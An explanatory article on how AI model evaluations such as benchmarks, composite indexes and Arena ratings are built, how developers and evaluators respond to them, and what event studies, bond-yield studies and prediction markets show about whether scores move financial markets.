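# When AI evaluation results move markets, and how that changes what gets measured

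## How are AI models rated, and how can a rating change what it rates?

Evaluations of AI models are tests that score what a model can do or how much harm it could cause. Investors, customers and developers act on those scores, so a developer has reason to care about the score as well as the model. In the last week of October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a private firm that tests AI models, revised the rules of its ranking, the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from fourth place to eighth or lower, although the model itself had not changed. A day later Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, and Google DeepMind put the model's Intelligence Index score at the top of the results table on its Gemini page.

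### Benchmarks and composite indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HLE-Diamond, for example, has 1,000 very hard exam questions, and a model gets one attempt at each. FrontierCode 2.0, built by the software company Cognition, is closer to a programmer's job, with 132 tasks in real open-source programs. Automatic checks and an AI judge assess whether the program's maintainer would accept each change. A model that fails any blocking check scores zero on that task.

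The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier, tests whether a model can carry out office chores across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Google DeepMind reports that its model Gemini 4 Argon scores 51.3% on Zapier's version. The same model scores 78% on a variant run by Artificial Analysis. That variant has 657 private tasks and gives partial credit for a half-finished chore, but no credit if the model breaks a rule while doing it.

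A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, divided into four equally weighted groups.

| Group | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out chores across office programs | 5% |
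| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source programs | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and admit ignorance when it has none | 15% |
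| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% |

Ten more points on FrontierCode therefore add 1.5 points to a model's index score, while ten more on GDP.pdf add half a point. Weights like these can decide the order of models with close scores. When the revised index came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, although Astra scored higher on both science tests. Somewhat more weight on science could have reversed their order. An index made only of Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro first, since its 67% was the highest score of any model on that test.

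Even within one test, somebody has to decide how heavily to penalize mistakes. AA-Omniscience counts towards the index in two parts, 10% for the share of questions a model gets right and 5% for avoiding hallucination, which means giving a wrong answer where the model should have admitted that it did not know. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was 10 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, but its hallucination rate was 11%, up from 4%. The extra accuracy adds a full point to the index and the extra hallucination subtracts about a third of a point, so Carbon scores higher on the two parts combined, though a hospital might weigh them differently.

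A score also depends on how the model is run. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. If test questions or answers turn up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well from memory. The usual defence is to use private tests, whose makers withhold the questions or the answers. These tests now make up 60% of the index.

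### Rankings by human vote

The best-known ranking by vote comes from Arena, a company formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user types a question, reads two answers from models whose names Arena hides, and votes for the better one. There is no answer key. Arena turns the votes into ratings by a method that chess federations use for players, the Elo system, in which only the gap between two ratings carries meaning:

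chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 100 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64 votes in every 100. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) gives the same figure. A gap of 200 points means 76 wins in 100. A gap of 10 points means only 51, though it can still move a model up a place in the table.

Ratings are calculated from votes by applying this logic in reverse. In the simplest version, every model starts at 1,000 and its rating moves after each vote by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. If the largest possible move is 32 points, a model with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points if it wins, as expected, and loses about 20 if it does not. If it wins 64 times in 100, the gains and losses cancel out and its rating stops drifting. At the end of 2023, Arena's researchers switched to fitting all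 the votes at once with a related statistical model, Bradley–Terry, which uses the same formula for the chance of winning but does not depend on the order in which votes arrive.

The votes measure preference. Tunguz cautions that the rating reflects taste in open-ended chat rather than reasoning or coding, and a voter who cannot check a proof may well choose the one that looks more convincing.

AI models, as well as human voters, now judge pairwise comparisons. For part of AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis has AI models pick the better of two pieces of work. It draws the judges from a panel of three to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family. The three come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have models in the ranking. To fit the resulting rating into its index, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1,609 becomes 55%, which at a weight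 of 15% contributes about 8 of the model's 59 index points.

### Safety tests, and who does the testing

Safety testers try to find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether people can talk it out of its safeguards. The results rarely reduce to one figure, and they are harder to interpret than a benchmark score because a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers did not try the right thing. A high score can also be a cause for concern. Google DeepMind's results table includes three cybersecurity benchmarks, among them ExploitGym, on which Carbon scores 54.8% and Argon 42.0%. A company that wants to find holes in its own software will see the higher score as an improvement, but someone worried about attackers may not.

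Developers do much of the testing themselves. They can test a model long before outsiders have access to it, and they report the results at launch on product pages and in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. They also choose what to show. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first on 14 of 17 lines in the results table on Google's page, which compares it with rivals that Google picked, but it came first on 4 of 9 tests in the Intelligence Index.

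Private firms such as Artificial Analysis and Arena run many of the public rankings, and companies with other products to sell, like Cognition and Zapier, write some of the tests. The non-profit Center for AI Safety made the exam behind HLE-Diamond with the company Scale AI, and METR, a non-profit research group in California, tests how far models can work on their own. Governments began evaluating models later and mostly look at security risks. Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release by agreement with the developers.

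### From a score to money and back

The loop between scores and money has four steps:

1. An evaluator, meaning any body that tests models and publishes or sells the results, releases a score.
2. Money or orders move. Investors trade shares, say, or a company changes its supplier of AI.
3. The rated parties respond, by building or tuning their next models with the score in mind. Evaluators respond as well, since a score that moves money is worth more to its owner and more to anyone who can cheat on it.
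4. The next score means something different from the last, even if its name and scale stay the same.

The loop can break at any of these points. Investors may ignore a score that contains no new information, and a developer has little reason to try to score well on a test that its customers never look at. Credit ratings, the grades that agencies give to debt, are the best-documented case in finance where the whole loop occurred.

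The investor George Soros called this kind of loop reflexivity. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), he pointed out that people in a market try to understand the situation and, by acting on their understanding, alter it. In his notation, a view y depends on the situation x, so y = f(x), but the situation also depends on the view, so x = φ(y). One of his examples is the boom in American conglomerates in the 1960s. Investors who expected fast growth bid up the shares, the companies used those expensive shares to buy other firms, and the purchases produced the growth in earnings per share that investors had expected. This worked until it grew too large to sustain. A score is reflexive when it changes behaviour in a way that then changes the score.

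Goodhart's law is narrower than reflexivity, which leaves open whether the loop makes the product better or worse. Goodhart's law predicts that the score will track quality less closely. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is slightly too strong, since some measures hold up fairly well under pressure, and "tends to lose its value" is closer to what Goodhart meant.

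When a model's score or rank changes, then, there are three quite different things that may have happened, and people often confuse them.

When a model's score rises, the product may have improved. A developer that wants a better FrontierCode score can train a model to write better code, which will also benefit customers who have never heard of FrontierCode. But the score may also rise without the product improving, because the developer trained on leaked questions or tuned the model to the quirks of one test. Evaluators can distinguish the two by giving the model new questions of the same kind and checking whether it still does better.

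The other possibility is that the evaluator changed the test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gave the model 55 points under the old rules and 46 under the new ones. We can't tell from the drop alone whether Moonshot had tuned Kimi to the old tests or whether the new ones happen to cover its weaker subjects. Evaluators sometimes change a test because they suspect that scores are rising faster than models are improving. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already given more weight to held-out test sets "to prevent gaming".

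### The law school rankings

Sociologists described this whole loop long before chatbots were ranked. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) examines how American law schools reacted to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking, which is also a composite index. In the years the paper covers, 40% of a school's score came from surveys of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25% from selectivity (chiefly new students' entrance-test scores and college grades), 20% from graduates' success in finding work and passing the bar exam, and 15% from resources such as spending per student.

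Espeland and Sauder relied mainly on long, open-ended interviews with deans, other administrators and faculty at schools high and low in the ranking. For a follow-up article in 2009, they interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members, according to the ABA Journal. Interviews suit the question because a school that distorts a statistic will not say so in its published figures. They are worse at measuring the size of the ranking's effects. A dean may blame the ranking for a decision the school would have made anyway, and no number of interviews will show how many applicants a school loses when it drops a place. Sauder and Ryon Lancaster had studied the effects on admissions in 2006, using admissions data, and found that rank affected both prospective students' choices and the schools' own admissions decisions.

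The schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and away from those in financial need. They posted glossy brochures to the people who filled in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, because a graduate who did not answer could hurt the school's figures. Some schools went further by admitting students with low test scores to part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count at the time, hiring their own unemployed graduates for a while, or encouraging applications from people they were going to reject, which made the schools look more selective.

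Some of this may have helped students, since a larger careers office can find people work. But listing a student as part-time instead of full-time improves only the score.

The ranking also became partly self-fulfilling. Schools ranked next to each other often differed very little, but applicants treated the differences as real, so a school that slipped attracted weaker applicants, whose test scores then lowered its rank the following year. Few respondents to the reputation surveys knew much about most of the nearly 200 schools on the list, and the previous year's ranking could influence their answers. Some universities also considered rank when dividing up their budgets, which in turn affected the resources part of the score.

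Law school rankings partly measure the students, so a good rank attracts students who raise it further. A good reputation does not itself improve an AI model's answers. First place can bring the developer revenue to buy computing power for its next model, but that effect is slower and much less certain. Ratings based on votes are closer to the law school case because a model's reputation could influence voters, though Arena prevents the most direct form of this by hiding the models' names.

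In the law school case, *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association also responded, tightening the rules for reporting jobs so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Sauder did not think this had deterred schools. In an interview in GSRA's *engines of anxiety* (2016), an article about his book with Espeland, he called it "a continual game" in which the magazine improves a measure and the schools find a way round it. According to the ABA Journal, Sauder and Espeland argued in their 2009 article that schools entrenched the rankings whether they manipulated them or resisted them.

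## Do evaluation results move share prices?

Share prices have moved sharply around the release of several AI models, and on one day in January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia alone lost more than half a trillion dollars in value. It is hard to show that evaluation results caused any of these moves, because companies usually publish a new model's scores on the same day as its price and marketing, and unrelated news arrives at the same time. Researchers have studied some of these episodes individually and others in groups of dozens, but no study has yet separated the effect of a score from the effect of the rest of the release.

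### How an event study works

The standard tool is the event study, which compares what a share did around an announcement with an estimate of what it would have done otherwise. The estimate usually comes from the market model. A researcher takes a stretch of ordinary trading before the event and fits a line relating the share's daily return to the market's:

expected return = α + β × market return

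β measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and α is its average drift when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding up the abnormal returns for each day of the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR.

Suppose a company with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 launches an AI model on a Monday.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
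|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +1.0% | +1.5% | +4.0% | +2.5% |
| Tuesday | −2.0% | −3.0% | −2.0% | +1.0% |

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is 3.5%, although the shareholders are only about 2% richer. On Tuesday the shares fell less than the market's movement would have predicted, though a newspaper might report only that they lost half their gains.

Whether a 3.5% CAR could be chance depends on how much the share normally moves. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over two days is 2% × √2, or about 2.8%. Dividing 3.5 by 2.8 gives a t-statistic of 1.2, and researchers normally want about 2 before they treat a result as more than chance. A single launch is therefore rarely conclusive. If the CAR averaged 3.5% over 30 unrelated launches, the t-statistic would be nearly 7.

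To estimate how much a piece of news moved a company's share price, a researcher has to know when investors learned it. The news also has to have surprised them, and nothing else important should have happened to the company in the same few days. The choice of comparison index can also distort the estimate. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economic consultancy Brattle, warns that news about one company also moves its rivals' shares. If AMD's shares rise on bad news about Intel, an index of chipmakers that includes AMD will rise too, and Intel's loss will look worse against that index than it was. AI news can also make a loss look too small. When a release lowers every chipmaker's shares at once, the index falls with them and hides part of the loss.

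### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 both came close to the best American models at the time, and share prices fell around both releases. Taboga (2026) compared the two episodes for Italy's central bank in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
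| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chipmakers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

These are plain price changes from the close on the first date to the close on the last. The American market fell by the same amount both times. The heaviest losses in 2025 were among companies that supply computing power, but in 2026 they were at two Chinese competitors of Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

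DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run, on 20 January 2025. The benchmark scores published with it were roughly level with those of OpenAI's o1 in maths and science. Yet most of the fall in share prices came on Monday 27 January, after investors had had a week to act on the scores. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), which puts Nvidia's loss at roughly $590 billion.

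Taboga, following market commentary from the time, attributes part of the reaction to R1's cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. If DeepSeek's claims were right, the industry would need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed, which would explain why Nvidia suffered most. Later analyses cast doubt on those claims.

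The cost explanation also has a timing problem. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure on 27 December, in a technical report on the underlying model, a month before the crash. If a week's delay counts against the scores as an explanation, this longer delay should also count against the training cost. The new information by 27 January was that people were downloading the app in huge numbers and that outside analysts had examined the model. Investors seem to have reacted once they believed that DeepSeek had trained a capable model cheaply. The scores were part of that story, since a cheap model that performed badly would not have changed anyone's forecast of chip sales.

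Kimi K3 moved prices faster, almost as soon as Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 (early on 17 July in China). K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index under the rules then in force, which put it third. It came first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see. Arena's chief executive said K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year" (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, Associated Press).

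Running all the tests in the Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Because K3 was not especially cheap, Taboga interprets its release as news that there was one more credible supplier at the going price, which is worse for rival developers than for chipmakers.

That reading of the table is plausible, but there are others. Some investors may have thought K3 was cheap. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), a market report published three days later, repeated the company's claim to rival the top American models "at a fraction of the cost". Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, described revived doubts about Silicon Valley's heavy spending, although analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise. Investors may also have learned from the first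 episode. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so anyone who sold in the DeepSeek panic had reason to be calmer about the next Chinese model that seemed cheap. Either possibility makes it harder to treat the gap between Nvidia's two falls as a measure of how much cost matters.

Zhipu's fall is the best candidate for a share price drop caused by a lost ranking. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest Intelligence Index score of any open-weight model until K3 overtook it, and Zhipu's shares lost more than a third of their value. Shares in MiniMax, whose M3 had been the only open-weight model to accept both images and video, fell 17%. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models but have other large businesses, and their shares moved by −0.7%, −1.3% and +3.9% respectively.

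Part of Zhipu's 35.1% fall since the close on 15 July came before Moonshot released K3, though. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026), a report on the Hong Kong close, puts the fall on 17 July alone at 28.49%, so the shares must already have dropped about 9% on 16 July, before the release. Word of K3 may have leaked, or investors may have been selling for some other reason.

Investors had other reasons to sell Zhipu's shares. In *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* ("Zhipu plunges, and Kimi is only the trigger"), Zhang (2026) cites K3's first place at Arena but puts more weight on Zhipu's finances. The company had listed in January and spent 93% of the proceeds by the end of June. On 9 July it announced a sale of new shares to raise about HK$31 billion, which it expected to use up by the end of 2027. Investors had tolerated this because Zhipu's revenue was growing very fast, and a strong free rival made that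 growth look less secure. The shares fell another 19.56% on Monday 20 July, bringing the loss over two trading days to more than 40%.

A strong free rival like K3 would have hurt Zhipu even if nobody had ranked it, because customers could have tried it and switched. Investors probably learned of the threat sooner because of the rankings, which perhaps also made it more vivid, but that doesn't mean the rankings caused the loss.

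Taboga does not claim to have measured the effect of either release. Both windows were within an earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares more broadly, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga adds that the falls are not even upper limits on the effect of the releases, because the other news may have pushed prices up as well as down.

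The estimated effect on Nvidia's shares depends on how we adjust for the market. If Nvidia normally moves roughly 2% for every 1% move in the S&P 500, its expected return was −3.0% in both windows. Its abnormal return was then −14.0% in January 2025 and −1.6% in July 2026, the latter within its usual range for a couple of days. Measured against the chipmakers' index, with a β of 1, its abnormal return was −7.9% in the first window and +1.2% in the second. The January fall is large on both measures, but the second measure suggests that Kimi K3 was, if anything, good for Nvidia.

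### Gemini 3 and Alphabet's shares

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it soon topped the rankings of LMArena (since renamed Arena). *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google's revenge* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that by 25 November shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, had risen 11% in five days, while AMD had fallen more than 13% and Oracle more than 10%. Analysts cared about the model's quality. The investment firm D.A. Davidson called it "current state of the art", and Bank of America said that it helped Google close a perceived gap with rivals such as OpenAI.

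But Alphabet's shares rose almost 19% over the whole month, so they had already gained about 7% before those five days began. Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'*, report that the company had added nearly $1 trillion in value since mid-October, a month before the launch, and give several explanations. Warren Buffett's company had taken a $4.9 billion stake. Google's cloud revenue was up 34% on the year before, and a court had declined to break the company up. In October the AI developer Anthropic had agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips.

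On Monday 24 November, a news site reported that Meta was in talks to use Google's chips as well, and Alphabet's shares rose sharply. Nvidia fell as much as 5.5% the next day. The Meta report is a much more plausible explanation for Nvidia's fall than a chatbot ranking that was several days old. But the report came within five days of the model taking first place on LMArena, so an event study with a five-day window would attribute the effects of both to Gemini 3.

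### Averages over many releases

Unrelated news matters less in a large sample, where it should be good as often as bad. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined American shares around 65 releases between March 2024 and early 2026. They classed the 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as frontier and the other 36 as non-frontier.

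They studied other companies' shares rather than the developers' own. Using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models, they measured how fast AI use was growing each week and how closely each company's shares had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks. Their measure, the AI beta, does not simply pick out technology companies. Averaged over the whole period, the advertising-software company AppLovin and the travel site Expedia are near the top, while the chipmaker AMD and the vaccine maker Moderna are near the bottom.

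The gap for each release is the return on the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas minus the return on the fifth with the lowest. The table gives the average gap, with its t-statistic in brackets. Day 0 is the day of the release, or the next trading day if markets were closed. The last adjustment removes returns that companies tend to earn because of traits such as their size, profitability or a recent run of gains.

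| Releases and adjustment | Day −1 to +1 | Day 0 to +1 | Day 0 to +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, unadjusted | 1.13% (2.59) | 0.70% (1.95) | 1.73% (3.31) |
| Frontier, market model | 1.09% (2.21) | 0.68% (1.78) | 1.23% (2.12) |
| Frontier, five factors and momentum | 0.61% (1.62) | 0.45% (1.53) | 0.93% (1.80) |
| Other, unadjusted | 0.46% (1.49) | 0.38% (1.58) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Other, market model | 0.29% (0.86) | 0.19% (0.78) | 0.71% (1.75) |
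| Other, five factors and momentum | 0.28% (1.19) | 0.15% (0.86) | 0.25% (0.72) |

Companies with high AI betas outperformed those with low ones around frontier releases, but the evidence weakens as the adjustments get stricter. None of the frontier results reaches a t-statistic of 2 after the fullest adjustment, and two intermediate adjustments give only about 1.4 for the longest window. The gap also starts to open before the release date, which could reflect leaks or an unrelated trend.

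The table is weak evidence that investors respond more to better models. Before adjustment, the average gap in the longest window is 0.75 percentage points larger for the frontier group, but if the two groups are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.65 points, which gives a t-statistic of only 1.2. The frontier label also doesn't depend on performance. Meta's Llama 3.3, an efficiency upgrade, counts as frontier because Meta made it, while xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 do not.

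DeepSeek R1, one of the 29 frontier releases, shows how much the choice of window matters. American markets were closed on 20 January 2025, so day 0 is 21 January and the crash of 27 January falls on day 4, outside the two shorter windows.

### Bond yields

Two related studies look at government bonds instead of shares. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it now, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The payments on a US Treasury bond do not depend on any AI company's profits, so if its yield changes around the time of a release, investors may have changed their minds about something broader, such as economic growth.

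*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term bond yields tend to fall around major AI model releases. The first version covered releases from 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 revision extends the sample to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, all for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because they appeared most consistently near the top of Arena's ranking. At some maturities the average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point, which is large for such a big market, and the fall lasted about six weeks.

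To check that this was not luck, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates. After a correction for having tested many bonds, a result as extreme as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of the release, and 13% of the time with 30 days either side.

They then sorted the releases by how the median forecast for the arrival of a "general" AI moved on the forecasting site Metaculus, as a rough guide to the news in each one. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, with a corrected probability of 0.7% in the shorter window, and showed no significant change around the 13. So bond investors may distinguish between impressive and disappointing models. Metaculus forecasts are not evaluation scores, but forecasters can consider benchmark results,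 and the question itself requires the AI to do well on several benchmarks.

The direction of the effect is puzzling, because if investors expected AI to make everyone richer, they would have less reason to save, and yields should rise. The paper discusses several explanations, including lower expectations of growth and a shift of wealth towards people who save more, but its data cannot distinguish between them.

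Andrews and Farboodi also ran the test on shares. The S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly behaved as they did around the random dates. This is weak evidence that investors in shares ignore new models, because the test covers 30 trading days before and after each release, and a share as volatile as Nvidia can move a lot in that time for other reasons. For example, the main sample excludes DeepSeek, but Nvidia's 17% fall in the DeepSeek crash still affects the results because it came in the run-up to five releases by other companies.

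*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the earlier version of the study to 47 models and found that bond yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed releases. The yield on 30-year bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after the release of a closed model, whose developer keeps the trained parameters private, than 15 trading days before it. Over the same window, the yield rose 0.11 to 0.15 points around open-weight releases. The average across both kinds was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may be reacting to who will profit from it, though the release dates could also have coincided with other news.

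Björkegren's paper also has the most direct test of Arena scores. It divides the models into those with above-median and below-median scores, and separately by how far each model was behind the leader when it came out. Neither split made a meaningful difference to the results for bond yields. This is weak evidence against the idea that scores drive the market. The scores come from a single snapshot in August 2025, so they are not the ones investors saw when a 2023 model came out. Models have also improved so quickly that dividing them by score is close to dividing them by age. Measuring the distance to the leader avoids that second problem, but with only 47 models and two kinds of release that have opposite effects, the test could easily miss a modest effect. Björkegren also looked at shares and found the results too noisy to interpret with much confidence.

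### How much of the reaction is due to the score?

Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), which has no named author, does start from scores. It lists 392 occasions on which a model set a new record on one of 46 benchmarks, and uses the market model to calculate cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) from two days before each record to ten days after. The average CAR is +2.4% for Google's 64 records (t = 3.5) and −1.3% for OpenAI's 169 (t = −3.7). OpenAI had no listed shares, so the analysis uses Microsoft's.

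The page's headline conclusion is "Markets don't care", but its table marks the result for each of the four companies listed as statistically significant. The table is probably the less reliable of the two, because a new model often breaks several records on the day it comes out and the analysis appears to count each record as a separate event. The row labelled Microsoft has four events and an infinite t-statistic, which is possible only if all four had exactly the same return. They were almost certainly the same few days of trading, counted four times. If OpenAI's 169 records came from, say, 20 launches, the t-statistic of −3.7 would shrink to about −1.3.

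Better counting would not solve the main problem, which Synopticon Research acknowledges. Launches come with new prices, marketing and partnerships, and any of these could move the shares. In principle, a researcher could separate them with a regression:

abnormal return = a × score surprise + b × price surprise + c × publicity + noise

Here a is the effect of the score. It can be estimated only if scores, prices and publicity vary independently, and they seldom do. A company that has the best model will advertise the fact, so few record-breaking models launch quietly.

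Surprise is also hard to measure. Share prices should respond only to the part of a score that investors did not expect. If investors were already sure that Gemini 3 would take first place on LMArena, for example, the result should have had little effect on Alphabet's share price. Studies of company profits can subtract analysts' published forecasts from the actual result, but there is no comparable set of forecasts for benchmark scores. Betting odds on which company will top a leaderboard could fill part of the gap. Without such a measure, a study will average together models that beat expectations and models that fell short, and their effects on share prices may cancel out.

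There are also too few releases to detect small effects. Suppose Alphabet's abnormal returns over two days have a standard deviation of 2.5%. With 30 releases, the average effect would have to be about 1.3% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Alphabet was worth nearly $4 trillion in November 2025, so 1.3% is around $50 billion. An effect half that size would matter a lot to Google, but an event study would probably miss it.

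A score may have relatively little effect on the share price of a large company like Alphabet or Microsoft, because most of its revenue comes from businesses other than AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on their models, but neither was listed during the episodes above. The closest thing to a share price for them in July 2026 was a pair of futures contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges, which fell 5.0% and 1.8% around the release of K3. Taboga warns that trading in such contracts may be too thin for their prices to be informative. Listed companies that depend heavily on their models, like Zhipu and MiniMax, have only a few months of price history.

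Taboga doubts that investors should pay much attention to rankings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 and went to the top of the Intelligence Index, and a lead that lasts for days cannot be worth much unless it brings in customers who stay. On this view, owning the data centres and having customers' trust matter more. But this is an argument about how much a model's rank should matter, and people trading in the first hours after a launch may have little else to go on.

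Nobody has published a study of how share prices respond when models' scores change but the models do not. Such a study would be a cleaner test, because a new product or a price cut could not explain any movement in share prices. Many scores changed this way when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October.

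## By what other routes does a score become money?

Betting contracts on a leaderboard pay out according to the score alone, so they avoid the main problem of the share-price studies. Publicity, sales and fund-raising involve far more money, but a score is only one of many influences on them.

### Betting on a leaderboard

Prediction markets are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 60 cents, traders think the event has roughly a 60% chance. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known exchanges, offer contracts on AI rankings.

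One Polymarket contract asked which company would have the top AI model at the end of December 2025. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces the terms. Polymarket would check Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December and pay those who had bet on the company with the highest-scoring model. If two models had the same score, the company whose name came first in the alphabet would win, so Google would win a tie with OpenAI. Arena lets models share first place when the votes cannot separate them, but the contract required a single winner. Polymarket paid those who had bet on Google.

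The terms also required Arena's "style control" to be on. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type, and style control is a statistical adjustment that tries to remove this advantage. In simplified form, Arena adds a term for length and formatting to its formula:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(gap + style advantage)/400))

Suppose model A wins 53% of its votes against model B. Without style control, A's rating is 21 points higher. But suppose A also writes longer answers, and the extra length is worth 30 points, as estimated from all the votes. Style control subtracts those 30 points, which puts A 9 points behind B. The votes are the same, but a contract on A that would have paid $1 now pays nothing.

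In September 2025, Polymarket offered contracts both with and without style control. The one in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* had style control on and paid out on Google. Another, listed by the trade-tracking site Struct, was settled from the same leaderboard at the same minute, but with style control off. The main August contract also had it off. OpenAI's GPT-5 took first place at Arena that month, according to *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anyone who bet on OpenAI because of such reports needed to check that GPT-5 was also first with style control off.

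Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* gives a trading volume of $7.5 million for that contract. The December contract reached $2.4 million, and the September contract with style control turned on reached only $302,000. These figures probably overstate the money at stake, because they may well count every share at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid. In December, traders exchanged $490,000 of contracts on the French company Mistral, which was never likely to win, and only $147,000 on Google. A related contract on "Company B", a placeholder for a company that Polymarket might add later, had a volume of $447,000 according to Struct, but in its last trades, blocks of about 16,000 shares sold for $16 a block.

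Kalshi's contract is on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so models cannot memorize the answers. SUN MEDIA's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that Kalshi will pay on whichever company leads LiveBench's coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Kalshi will ignore later revisions, so a scoring error that LiveBench corrects that afternoon would still decide who gets paid.

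In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and traders were offering almost 60 cents for the Anthropic contract. A panel of eight forecasters was less sure, with median estimates of 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. It also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi had not listed would win, and then all nine contracts would pay nothing. This was plausible because Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place with a model it had made by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3. The original K3 was ninth.

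By 2026, people could also bet on a model's score. A page from Struct shows Polymarket traders giving a 97% chance that the next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena's leaderboard at 1,530 or more, and a 3% chance that it would reach 1,540. Prices like these could serve as the forecasts that event studies lack, but each contract had less than $60,000 in trading volume. Traders that confident about a ten-point range may also have already seen the score.

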